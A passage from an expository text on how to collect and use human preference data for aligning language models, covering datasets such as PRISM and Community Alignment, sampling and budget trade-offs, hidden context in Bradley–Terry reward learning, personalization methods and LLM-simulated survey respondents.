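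A dataset that can only be used to check averages can also leave serious errors undetected. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people choose option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is off by 60 percentage points for both, but its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is correct. Giving every group equal weight, whatever its size, protects small groups, but the result depends on who defines the groups. Splitting one group into two doubles its members' influence even if their views stay the same.

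### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people for the conversations in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. All were English speakers on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and took part in November and December 2023. For the UK and the US, they drew samples of at least 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They also ran 33 smaller studies in other countries, with quotas to give each region of the world a similar share. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

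Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values in their own words and how they thought an AI system should behave. Then 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The participant then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

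Who took part affected how the models ranked. One version of Llama 2 ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a model from the company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Part of this may be noise. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 random participants varied a good deal, and a regional sample is probably not much larger than that, since only about 900 people were spread over the rest of the world.

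Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting some participants choose a model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the representative US sample, selected each group's favourite model and measured how much the wider population liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked. When only men or only white people chose, the people left out tended to be worse off. However, 100 white people appeared to choose better for the US population on average than 100 representative people did, while leaving non-white participants worse off, which the national average alone would not show.

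No model was the first choice of most people. When participants in the US saw the most popular model beside three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Even after surveying the whole population, a developer would therefore still have to decide whether to serve everyone the same model.

### Community Alignment

Community Alignment, a larger dataset from the technology company Meta, covers fewer countries and more languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India contributed to it during two periods in 2025. A data-labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At each turn of a conversation, participants saw four responses and chose the one they preferred. Some opening prompts came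 from a fixed list, and the participants wrote the others.

| | Anthropic's preference data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| People in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 (UK and US) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
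| Shows which person gave each answer | No | Yes | Yes |

The main innovation is in the responses people choose between. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four responses are secular, people's choices can't reveal this difference, however many people answer. In the same way, the student's choice between two revision timetables couldn't show how much she cares about her family.

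Language models tend to produce sets of similar responses. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time to everyday prompts and looked for traditional values (such as religion and deference to authority) and "survival" values (economic and physical security). On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. For Community Alignment, the researchers generated three of the four opening responses this way and left the fourth as the model's default.

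They also tested what a model could learn from each kind of response set. An AI judge labelled responses to PRISM prompts according to one chosen value, and the researchers trained Llama models on the labels. When the judge always chose the more traditional response, a small Llama trained with DPO beat its untrained version on that value 56% of the time using the original PRISM responses and 81% of the time using deliberately dissimilar ones. The dissimilar sets gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. This is strong evidence that the options limit what a model can learn, though the test covered only a few broad values and the same judge labelled the data and scored the results. Nobody has shown that the same instruction brings out every difference that matters to people. A "none of these" option with space for the person's own answer would reveal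 some of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues used such a space in an early study with about 200 people per country.

Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts, each with four answers: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced and one default. They report wide differences within countries but little difference between them, and say that 21 language models answering in English matched only 41% of people's preferences.

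The differences between individuals are less certain than the similarity between countries. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which participants in the US picked 61% of the time. If the two main dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, a typical US participant has about three choices left per dimension. With so few choices, people with the same leanings would often get very different scores by chance. National averages don't have this problem because they cover thousands of people.

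Community Alignment's fixed prompts show directly how people disagree, because many people answered each one. But they largely leave out politics, physical health, human rights and some other topics, which the researchers told the model writing the prompts to avoid. Participants could raise these topics in their own prompts, but then there was usually nobody else's judgement to compare with theirs.

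### Whether demographic quotas capture values

Collectors usually try to make a sample representative by setting quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. These quotas correct the mix of values in the sample only to the extent that values correlate with those traits. Suppose half the people of every age care strongly about privacy, and those people join a research website at a third the rate of everyone else. They will make up 25% of the site's members, and also about 25% of a sample drawn from the site with age quotas, because they are equally underrepresented at every age.

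Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how much demographics reveal about people's judgements. A language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a *value profile*, a short description of values that would explain them. A second model then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The participants did not state these values themselves, so a profile is a guess. The researchers measured what any description R of a person adds by

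$$I = H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,R)$$

Here H is the average prediction error on new ratings Y of items X, measured as log loss. The first term is the error without any information about the person, and the second is the error with that information. Past ratings reduced the error most. Profiles kept over 70% of that reduction in the four large datasets, while demographics usually added little.

The researchers then grouped people by profile, with one description standing for each group, and compared the groups with the best single demographic division:

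| Dataset | Profile groups | Demographic division they outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (toxicity of chatbot conversations) | 2 | Country |
| A hate-speech dataset | 4 | How religious people were |
| OpinionQA (American political opinions) | 4 | Political ideology |

In DICES, the groups differed mainly in how easily people took offence, and when the researchers used four groups, demographics were spread almost evenly across them. In OpinionQA, the groups largely matched political ideology, which the model had not seen. Contrary to the general result, a full set of demographics, including political affiliation, predicted OpinionQA answers better than an individual value profile did.

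The comparison somewhat favors value profiles, because the researchers assigned people to them using ratings from the same task, and earlier ratings predict later ones better than age does. The result still shows that people in one demographic group can differ on what a dataset is meant to measure. But a collector can't set quotas for value profiles before asking any questions. A workable compromise is to give a large pool of people a short questionnaire about values, then recruit people with each pattern of answers for the longer study. This still leaves out people who never joined the pool.

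Demographics are still worth recording. Without them, Kirk and colleagues couldn't have found that non-white participants were worse off when white participants chose the model. Sorensen and colleagues also recommend collecting them to check for unfairness between groups, and found that demographics and profiles together generally predicted best. Wu and Bodhwani sensibly argue that demographic labels are useful for defining a population and auditing results, but don't justify assuming that a group has one typical opinion.

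### Language and meaning

A sample can't represent people who don't understand the questions. PRISM required English. In Community Alignment, people conversed in their own language, but the instructions were in English and participants had to give their explanations in English so that the company could check them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent people in places where nobody speaks English. The requirement probably also made it harder to recruit people with less education. In India, 82% of participants had completed some education beyond secondary school.

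Translation creates a different problem, because a careful translation may still not ask the same thing. A simple model of a person's answer to a survey question is

$$y = a_c + b_c\,v$$

where v is how much the person cares about something. The shift a_c and the stretch b_c depend on how people in country c understand the words and use the scale. Suppose people in two countries care equally about family, at v = 6, and b_c is 1 in both. If a_c is 0 in the first country and −1 in the second, their average answers are 6 and 5. An analyst who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in the second country care less.

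One question can't separate these explanations, but several questions about the same value can help. If a country's answers to one question don't fit its answers to the others, the translation of that question is the likely cause. This check fails if all the answers shift together, for example because people in one country avoid the ends of a scale. Asking people to rank values against each other removes a shift that affects all their answers equally. Ranking doesn't help when a term brings different things to mind in different countries, as environmental protection did for people in Brazil and the UK. To detect that, the collector has to interview some people in each country about how they understood the question.

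Randomly assigning half of the bilingual participants to each language version shows how much the language itself affects their answers. In the Indian part of the survey by Zhang and colleagues, half the participants instead read Hindi and half read English according to their preference, so any difference between the halves could come from the language or from the kind of people who prefer it.

The responses people choose between can also change with the language. Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. In English it stressed civic engagement and inclusivity, while in Hindi it stressed free access, neutrality and saving time. If a collector generates responses separately in each language, two countries may appear to have different preferences because their people chose from different options. Translating one set of responses for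 everyone avoids this, as professional translators did for the survey. But all the questions then start in English, and someone has to notice those that don't suit other countries, such as one about scoring well on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It would be better to have people in each country write some of the questions, then translate those for everyone else.

Even an accurate measure of values may not be useful for a new purpose. The traditional and survival dimensions come from the World Values Survey, where answers to questions about God, abortion and national pride differ strongly between countries. The everyday prompts in Zhang and colleagues' survey showed no such pattern. An old survey of national values would therefore have poorly predicted which answers people in these countries want from a chatbot.

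### How samples and labels go wrong

*Convenience samples* contain whoever was easiest to reach. Most of the judgements in Anthropic's preference data came from 28 of its 115 raters, so a model trained on it learns largely from those 28 people. The total number of comparisons doesn't show this imbalance, so it is better to check what share of the records the busiest contributors supplied. In Community Alignment, the median person completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so counting every conversation equally gives the busiest person almost ten times the influence of the median one.

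*Self-selection* can unbalance a sample even when the invitations are balanced. The company that hired people for Community Alignment could usually invite a balanced group, but some of those invited didn't take part. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the final participants were men, 74% were under 35 and 4% were 55 or older. The researchers added a second round of collection and selected smaller balanced subsets, but couldn't balance them on education. To detect such losses, a collector should compare the people invited with those who started and those who finished. It also helps to include a few questions from a good national survey, because a gap between the participants' answers and the survey's can reveal differences that quotas miss.

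People also choose what to talk about. In PRISM, older participants talked about elections more than younger ones did, and people in the US raised abortion more often than people anywhere else. Two groups may therefore rate a model differently because it handles one group's topics badly. Community Alignment avoids this problem for the prompts that many people answered.

Quality checks can affect whose values are recorded. Zhang and colleagues excluded more than 350 people who repeatedly failed attention tests or other checks, including an audit of their written explanations in English. A thoughtful participant with weak English might have failed that audit. Keeping the excluded records in a separate file would let researchers see whether the checks excluded more people from one group than from others.

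*Rubrics* are instructions that tell raters what counts as a good answer. They help raters judge whether a response is accurate, but they can overrule the rater's own view. If the student prefers blunt feedback on her essay and the rubric rewards politeness, she will choose the polite response, and a model will learn the rubric writer's preference. Signs of this are near-unanimous answers to contested questions and explanations that repeat the guidelines' wording. PRISM gave participants no definition of a good response, and Community Alignment told them to use only their own opinion. A collector who needs both personal and rubric-based judgements can ask for the personal ones first and store the two separately.

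*Aggregated labels* lose information that nobody can recover. Suppose ten people judge every response and the same three always disagree with the other seven. If the collector publishes only the majority answer, a model trained on the data can't learn the views of three of the ten people. Parappan and Henao (2026) point out in *Labels have Human Values* that minority views can also be lost without a vote, because a model trained on a crowd's pooled answers may average over people it can't tell apart. A file with no identifier for the person who gave each answer is a sign of this problem.

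Parappan and Henao propose a method that groups individual answers by the reasons people gave, by an expert list of values or by social and cultural background. It trains a model to be *calibrated* in every group, which means that when the model gives a judgement a 70% chance, about 70% of such cases in that group turn out that way. They report better predictions than existing methods on several datasets. The grouping requires a record of who answered and why.

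### Keeping and releasing individual records

Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing respondent-level or suitably disaggregated data alongside averages "whenever access, privacy, and licensing permit". With one row per answer and a stable code for each person, later users can group people differently, correct for who took part, check whether someone answers consistently and measure the uncertainty in results for small groups. They can also study combinations of answers, which separate totals for each question don't reveal.

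The same detail makes people easier to identify. PRISM replaces names with codes, the researchers checked the text for personal details, and the terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants. Kirk and colleagues say privacy risks remain because the conversations are so sensitive. Outside the UK and the US, their country studies averaged about 27 people. Six age bands, two genders and five religious categories make 60 combinations, so many of those participants must have a combination that no one else in their country's sample shares. A neighbour who knew that someone had taken part might find their record and read what they had said about religion or abortion.

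Value profiles add another risk, because a model may infer something that the participant never chose to reveal. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that having people write their own profiles may be better, and that describing groups instead of individuals could reduce the problem. But group descriptions may not protect people in small groups, and the people whom a collector makes a special effort to include are often the easiest to identify. A rule that hides results for groups of fewer than 20 people would remove the whole 1% group from a proportional sample of 1,000, because that group would have only 10 people.

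The best compromise is probably to store the full records securely and release them at two levels. The public version would contain individual answers with broad age bands and regions, but leave out free text and rare combinations of traits. Approved researchers could work with the full records under an agreement that forbids copying them or identifying anyone. Participants should know about both levels before they agree to take part, and be able to refuse both or allow only the public version. People who refuse may hold different values from those who accept, so the collector should also publish how many in each group refused.

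## Dividing the budget between more people and more answers per person

After choosing whom to sample, a data collector must decide how many answers to collect from each person. A budget for 1,000 answers could cover 1,000 people answering once or 100 people answering ten times. The better choice depends on whether the data need to describe a population or the individuals in it.

### Spending 1,000 answers

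Suppose the collector wants to know how much people care about privacy. Their true scores differ, with a variance of 1. Each person's answers also scatter around her own true score with a variance of 4, partly because questions differ and partly because some answers are passing ones. With m people and n answers from each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

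where σ_b² is the variance between people and σ_w² the variance within one person. For individuals, the figure to watch is *reliability*, the share of the variance in people's average scores that comes from real differences between them:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/n}$$

| People | Answers each | Variance of the population average | Reliability for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
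| 250 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.044 | 0.91 |

All four designs use 1,000 answers, so noise within people adds 0.004 to the variance in each design. Only recruiting more people reduces the rest of the variance. But the design that measures the population best, with one answer per person, is nearly useless for measuring individuals, because four-fifths of the variation between people's scores is noise. A reliability of 0.8 requires 16 answers per person, and 0.9 requires 36.

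If recruiting and briefing one person costs as much as k answers, the estimate of the population average is most precise with √(kσ_w²/σ_b²) answers per person, where σ_w² is the variance within a person's answers and σ_b² is the variance between people. With k = 4, σ_w² = 4 and σ_b² = 1, the best number is four answers per person. A budget worth 5,000 answers then covers 625 people and gives an estimate with a variance of 0.0032, compared with 0.005 if the same budget is spent on 1,000 people who answer once each.

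These calculations need both variances, but a design with one answer per person gives only their sum, 5. A pilot in which a few dozen people each answer several questions would give rough estimates of both.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a similar result for reward models that know which person they are predicting. They bound the gap between a model's average loss on the collected data and its average loss over the whole population:

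$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gm\left(\frac{V_w}{n}+V_b\right)}\right]$$

V_w is the variance of the loss within one person, V_b is the variance of the average loss between people, and g = ln(2/δ), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a loss between 0 and 1, with V_w = 0.04, V_b = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.020 for 1,000 people with one answer each and 0.047 for 100 people with ten answers each. Unlimited answers from those 100 people would lower the bound only to 0.042, because more answers from the same people don't show what other people would have said.

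For a fixed number of answers, the bound is lowest when everyone answers once. This is good advice for checking a given model but little help in learning what one person values. Barreto and colleagues' second bound, for models chosen by training, grows with the variety of models considered. A model that can treat every person differently therefore needs more data, and the extra freedom is wasted if people largely agree.

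The budget also limits how many different questions can be asked. Collecting only one answer per question gives the most precise average over all possible questions, but it can't show which questions people disagree on. If 20% of people hold a minority view on a question, a random sample of three people will include nobody with that view 51% of the time, and a sample of ten will include nobody with it 11% of the time.

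### What pooled answers hide

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B by 1 point, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 points. If everyone answers accurately, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points on average. The comparisons don't show this because they record only which reply each person prefers, not by how much.

Noise in people's answers can reverse the vote. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, those who mildly prefer A pick B more than a quarter of the time, while those who favour B almost never pick A, so B wins 56% of the comparisons. The winner therefore depends on how carefully people answer, even if their values stay the same.

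*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this as *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the answers but that the model doesn't receive. The obvious example is who answered, but the day of the week or the instructions to raters can also be hidden context. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a term from voting theory for an option's average chance of beating another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

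For example, let 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The trained model gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known flaws of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head-to-head. The result is defensible here because B is nobody's last choice.

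The dependence on C is more worrying for a data collector. If C were instead a slightly worse copy of A, which everyone ranked just below A, the Borda counts would be 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, even though nobody's view of A and B had changed. Whoever writes the responses can therefore change the winner by adding options that few people want. Raters can also change it by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that they may have a reason to do so. In the table's example, the 60% could bring A back to the top by pretending to prefer C to B.

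Small groups with strong needs are at particular risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions and learns from customers who mostly come from richer families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot stops mentioning it. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it deprives a few of information that decides whether they can afford to study.

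Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns from comparisons alone will get some population's average preferences wrong, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking does match the average if hidden context shifts the value of every option independently and in the same way, with no option more divisive than another. Values are unlikely to meet this condition, since some subjects divide people much more than others.

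*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a training rule that works when a panel containing people of every type judges each pair. The rule uses only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one person picks A over B are e^Δ, where Δ is how much she prefers A. Multiplying these odds across the panel gives the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B, so the logarithm of the result is the sum of everyone's preferences. If three people prefer A by 1 and two prefer B by 5, the sum is 3 − 10 = −7, and dividing by five gives the correct average, −1.4. However, most of the answers would go unused, because only about 2% of such panels would be unanimous, and only about one in 57,000 would be unanimous for A.

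Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy that detects hidden context without removing it. Their *distributional preference learning* gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a beats b is

$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks a response that people judge by different standards. For a whole dataset, they compute r², the share of all variation in scores that the responses themselves explain.

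They tried this on Anthropic's preference data, half of which compares responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two together, so the method detected the mix of aims without being given that information. A second version, which allowed score distributions of any shape, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 is the lowest value in one version and the middle value in the other, r² is useful for comparing datasets but not as a fixed threshold.

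A system can also use the spread to be more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, the second version preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time when it used average scores. When it used a very pessimistic score for each response, the rate fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. But this caution penalises any response that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs, so the information about the Pell Grant would probably lose again.

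### Designs that fail at any size

Some designs can't reveal differences between people, however many people answer. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, people are spread evenly over all six possible rankings. If each person compares only one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the answers can't distinguish them.

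Asking each person to pick a favourite from all three options distinguishes the two populations, because nobody in the first picks B, while a third of the people in the second do. A full ranking also reveals the two opposing camps directly.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a general version in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume each person scores a response by a weighted sum of known features and chooses by the logistic formula. If half the people have weights β and the other half have −β, people split 50–50 on every pair of responses, whatever β is. One comparison per person therefore can't identify how the weights vary across the population, even with infinitely many people.

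Suppose the only feature is bluntness, and three versions of some feedback score 1, 0 and −1 on it. If half the students have a weight of 2 and half have −2, about 12% will choose the middle version. If all the students are indifferent to bluntness, 33% will. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues that one choice among three options per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires infinitely many people, options whose features vary sufficiently between questions, and other mild conditions. It also assumes that the features are the right ones, which nobody can guarantee for values.

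Linking several answers to the same person is the other escape. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous choices between two options leave open. If 60% choose A, persistent disagreement between people, measured as a variance, could be anything from 0 to 0.96. The share of people with no real preference could be anything from 0 to 80%. Repeating the question to the same people settles the first quantity, since

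$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where τ is the persistent disagreement, D_different is how often two people give different answers and D_same is how often one person gives two different answers. In the kidney example, two people disagree 48% of the time. If nobody ever changes her own answer, τ is 0.96, and if people contradict themselves just as often as they contradict others, τ is 0. The share with no preference needs an option to say so.

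Where the next part of the budget should go depends on this distinction. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging the answers if disagreement is mostly noise, building a personal model if it persists, and asking more questions if many people have no preference. For one question that sits 0.13 from the dividing lines, their guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single answers for 95% confidence. In their simulations, 512 single answers and at most 64 of every other kind were enough to choose reliably. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the amount of real data needed is probably between the two.

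Several answers per person may still be too few. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) describes each item by d numbers and assumes that each person prefers whichever item is closer to their own ideal. The researcher wants to learn the measure of distance, which everyone shares and which determines how much each kind of difference between items matters. If each person makes d comparisons or fewer, and the items have no special structure, the data contain no information about this measure, even if infinitely many people report exactly how much they prefer one item to the other.

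With d qualities, the shared measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and each person's ideal adds another d. For ten qualities, that makes 55 shared unknowns and ten more for each participant. A person's ideal alone can account for up to ten of their answers, so 1,000 answers give no information about the shared measure if they come from 1,000 people with one each or 100 people with ten each. Fifty people with 20 answers each provide 1,000 equations for 555 unknowns. In general, with K people, it is enough for the number of answers per person to grow as d + d²/K.

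The researcher can avoid this by choosing the items. If they fall into groups that differ in only a few respects, each person can answer a few questions within one group, and the researcher can assemble the full measure from the groups. For example, if the replies in a group differ only in tone and length, each person needs to give more than two answers instead of more than ten. Such a group determines three of the 55 numbers, so the researcher would need at least 19 suitable groups. This is practical when someone writes the options for the purpose, but much less so with scraped data.

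### Sharing information between people

A collector who can't afford 16 answers from everyone can borrow from other people's answers. The simplest *hierarchical model* assumes that each person's true score is a draw from a common distribution. The best estimate for one person is then

$$\text{estimate}=R\times\text{her own average}+(1-R)\times\text{the population average}$$

with R the reliability. Suppose the population average is 0 and the student's answers average 3. After one answer her estimate is 0.6, and after ten it is 2.1. With one answer, this reduces the average squared error from 4 to 0.8. Guessing the population average for everybody would already give 1, however, so most of the gain comes from hardly listening to the individual.

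Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf apply the same idea to whole reward functions. One of their models also gives each demonstrator her own degree of care in choosing. Without this, someone who answers carelessly could appear to have weak or unusual values. Yu and colleagues used meta-learning to infer a hidden context from one demonstration, and the same method can treat the person as the hidden context.

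Barreto and colleagues share the criteria by which people judge and leave the weights personal. The reward that person h gives to response y to prompt x is

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_k w_{hk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Training learns the *reward features* φ from everyone's comparisons. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only her weights w need fitting, which is an ordinary classification problem with one unknown per feature. In experiments with language models, the method's advantage over a single shared reward grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed, as the theory predicts. The dataset only needs a code that shows which answers came from the same person.

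Chidambaram and colleagues group people into types instead. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks blunt feedback 80% of the time while the other picks it 30% of the time. If the student picks the blunt version four times out of five, the chance that she belongs to the first type is 94%. Five answers are enough because each type's preferences are already known. The method alternates between assigning people to types and training a model for each type. When a developer can release only one model, a second step looks for the one whose largest shortfall for any type is smallest.

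Well-chosen questions further reduce the number of answers needed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans which of 19 values they saw expressed in posts from X. Each person rated 30 posts, which gave 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. People agreed very little, with an average rank correlation of 0.201 between two people's ratings of the same post, though this measure understates agreement on posts that express few values.

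To adapt to individuals, the researchers first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on every value. They used principal component analysis to find patterns of disagreement, then picked the post and value that best represented each of the 25 largest. All 1,079 participants answered these 25 calibration questions. A statistical model combined their answers with predictions from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on the posts with the most agreement.

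| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| The same, adapted with 25 calibration answers | 0.334 |

Most of the improvement over another person's ratings came before any personalisation, and the calibration answers added 0.04. Another person's ratings are also an easy baseline to beat, because they contain that person's own noise. Epstein and colleagues tested the model on new posts, but its training data included other ratings from the same people, so its accuracy for new people is unknown. The study measured which values people see in a post rather than which values they hold, although for eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were also more likely to see it.

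Selecting questions only for large disagreements left out several values, including humility, respect and societal security, even though humility was one of the values on which individuals differed most from the consensus. The 25 patterns explained 86% of the disagreement, but 51 people can produce at most 50 patterns, so some of the 25 may be quirks of that small group. Anyone who copies the design should use a larger pilot and include at least one question for every value.

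### When borrowing erases a minority

Borrowing treats a person as similar to the others until her answers show otherwise. Suppose that students who like blunt feedback make up only 5% of the population in the earlier example. If a student again makes four blunt choices out of five, the probability that she belongs to this group is now 43%, so the system would treat her as one of the majority. Eight blunt choices out of ten would raise the probability to 92%. Members of a small group therefore have to answer more questions than other people before a system classifies them correctly.

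The hierarchical estimate has the same effect on a whole group at once. If everyone in the group has a true score of 3 and answers once, their estimates average 0.6. The errors don't cancel because they are all in the same direction. Recruiting more people from the majority makes this worse, if anything, because the population average becomes more certain and the group's share of it shrinks. Reward features can fail more completely. If hardly anyone in the training data chose on the basis of faith, there may be no feature that represents it, and then no set of weights will describe a person for whom faith comes first.

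Average accuracy won't show any of this. A better check is to hold back some of each person's answers and predict them with both the shared model and a model fitted only to that person's remaining answers. If the personal model does better, using other people's answers is making the predictions for that person worse. The check needs perhaps 20 or 30 answers per person, so a collector could run it on a subsample that includes extra members of small groups. If the shared model's errors for members of a small group go in the same direction, the model should pull their estimates towards that group's average instead of everyone's.

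### Whom to ask next

Collectors can also direct questions to the people whom the data represent worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a language model's guess at every person's answer to every question, and decide which guesses to replace with real answers. The value of asking person i question j is roughly

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times w_i\times(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

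Here s is the expected error of the guess, M is the number of questions and w is the priority the collector gives this person. U measures how accurately the data represent her so far, on a scale up to 1, and ε is a small constant. At ρ = 1 the last factor disappears, and the method picks the largest weighted gain. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the data represent badly. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the values used in the main experiments, the same improvement counts about four times as much for someone with U = 0.6 as for someone with U = 0.9.

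Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing the average can leave one group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met everyone's. For example, if the next question gains 0.1 for anyone in one group and 0.2 for anyone in another, a collector trying to maximize the average will ask only the second group until there are no questions left to ask it.

In tests on simulated people from four regions, with a budget for 20% of the answers, accuracy was 81% to 82% with no real answers, about 85% with randomly chosen ones and 90% with the method. For the worst-represented tenth of people, random choice reached about 82% and the method 87%. Doubling the priority of a chosen tenth raised that group's accuracy by nine to ten points and used over a third of the budget, but lowered accuracy overall and for the worst-represented tenth. Also lowering ρ to −5 restored 1.2 to 1.5 points of the worst-represented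 tenth's accuracy.

These figures describe the dataset, and the differences nearly vanished after training, at least for these simulated people. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the priorities, the trained models' accuracy varied by at most 0.13 points on any of their measures, less than the gain over random questions. The accuracy figures also depend on counting a real answer as free of error. One answer from a real person is noisy, and the collector would need several from someone who answers inconsistently.

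*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) deals with the related choice of what to ask. Its robots learn from human teaching, detect which features the teaching left unclear and ask about those next. The two approaches could be combined, since a student whose answers already show clearly how much she likes blunt feedback may never have faced a choice that involves her family.

Ding and colleagues estimate the errors in one language model's guesses by comparing them with the guesses of three other models. Like active sampling of situations, this method depends on recognising what the data leave out. It can't detect a mistake that all four models share, so part of the budget should go to people chosen at random within each group.

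## Using language models in place of new human data

Ding and colleagues replaced only some of a language model's guesses with people's real answers. If the guesses were good enough, data collectors could keep nearly all of them and recruit very few participants.

The case for using language models in place of new human data is strong. They learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they wanted, judge one another and regret their choices, none of which appears in a log of the student's week. The text probably also contains many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people share, for example that someone who puts off revision usually still wants to pass. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted the average judgement of how appropriate behaviour was in 555 everyday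 scenarios more accurately than any of the human participants did.

If a language model has already learned a good deal about how students, families and money interact, a short conversation with a student could be enough for it to predict most of what she would say. Researchers would then need only one interview per person instead of years of surveys and logs.

### Simulating a thousand people

The best test of this idea is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which has since been updated with results from Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money, then repeated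 these measures two weeks later. The researchers gave the model information about one person at a time and told it to answer as that person, withholding that person's answer to the question being tested.

| Source of the prediction | Matches with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
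| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

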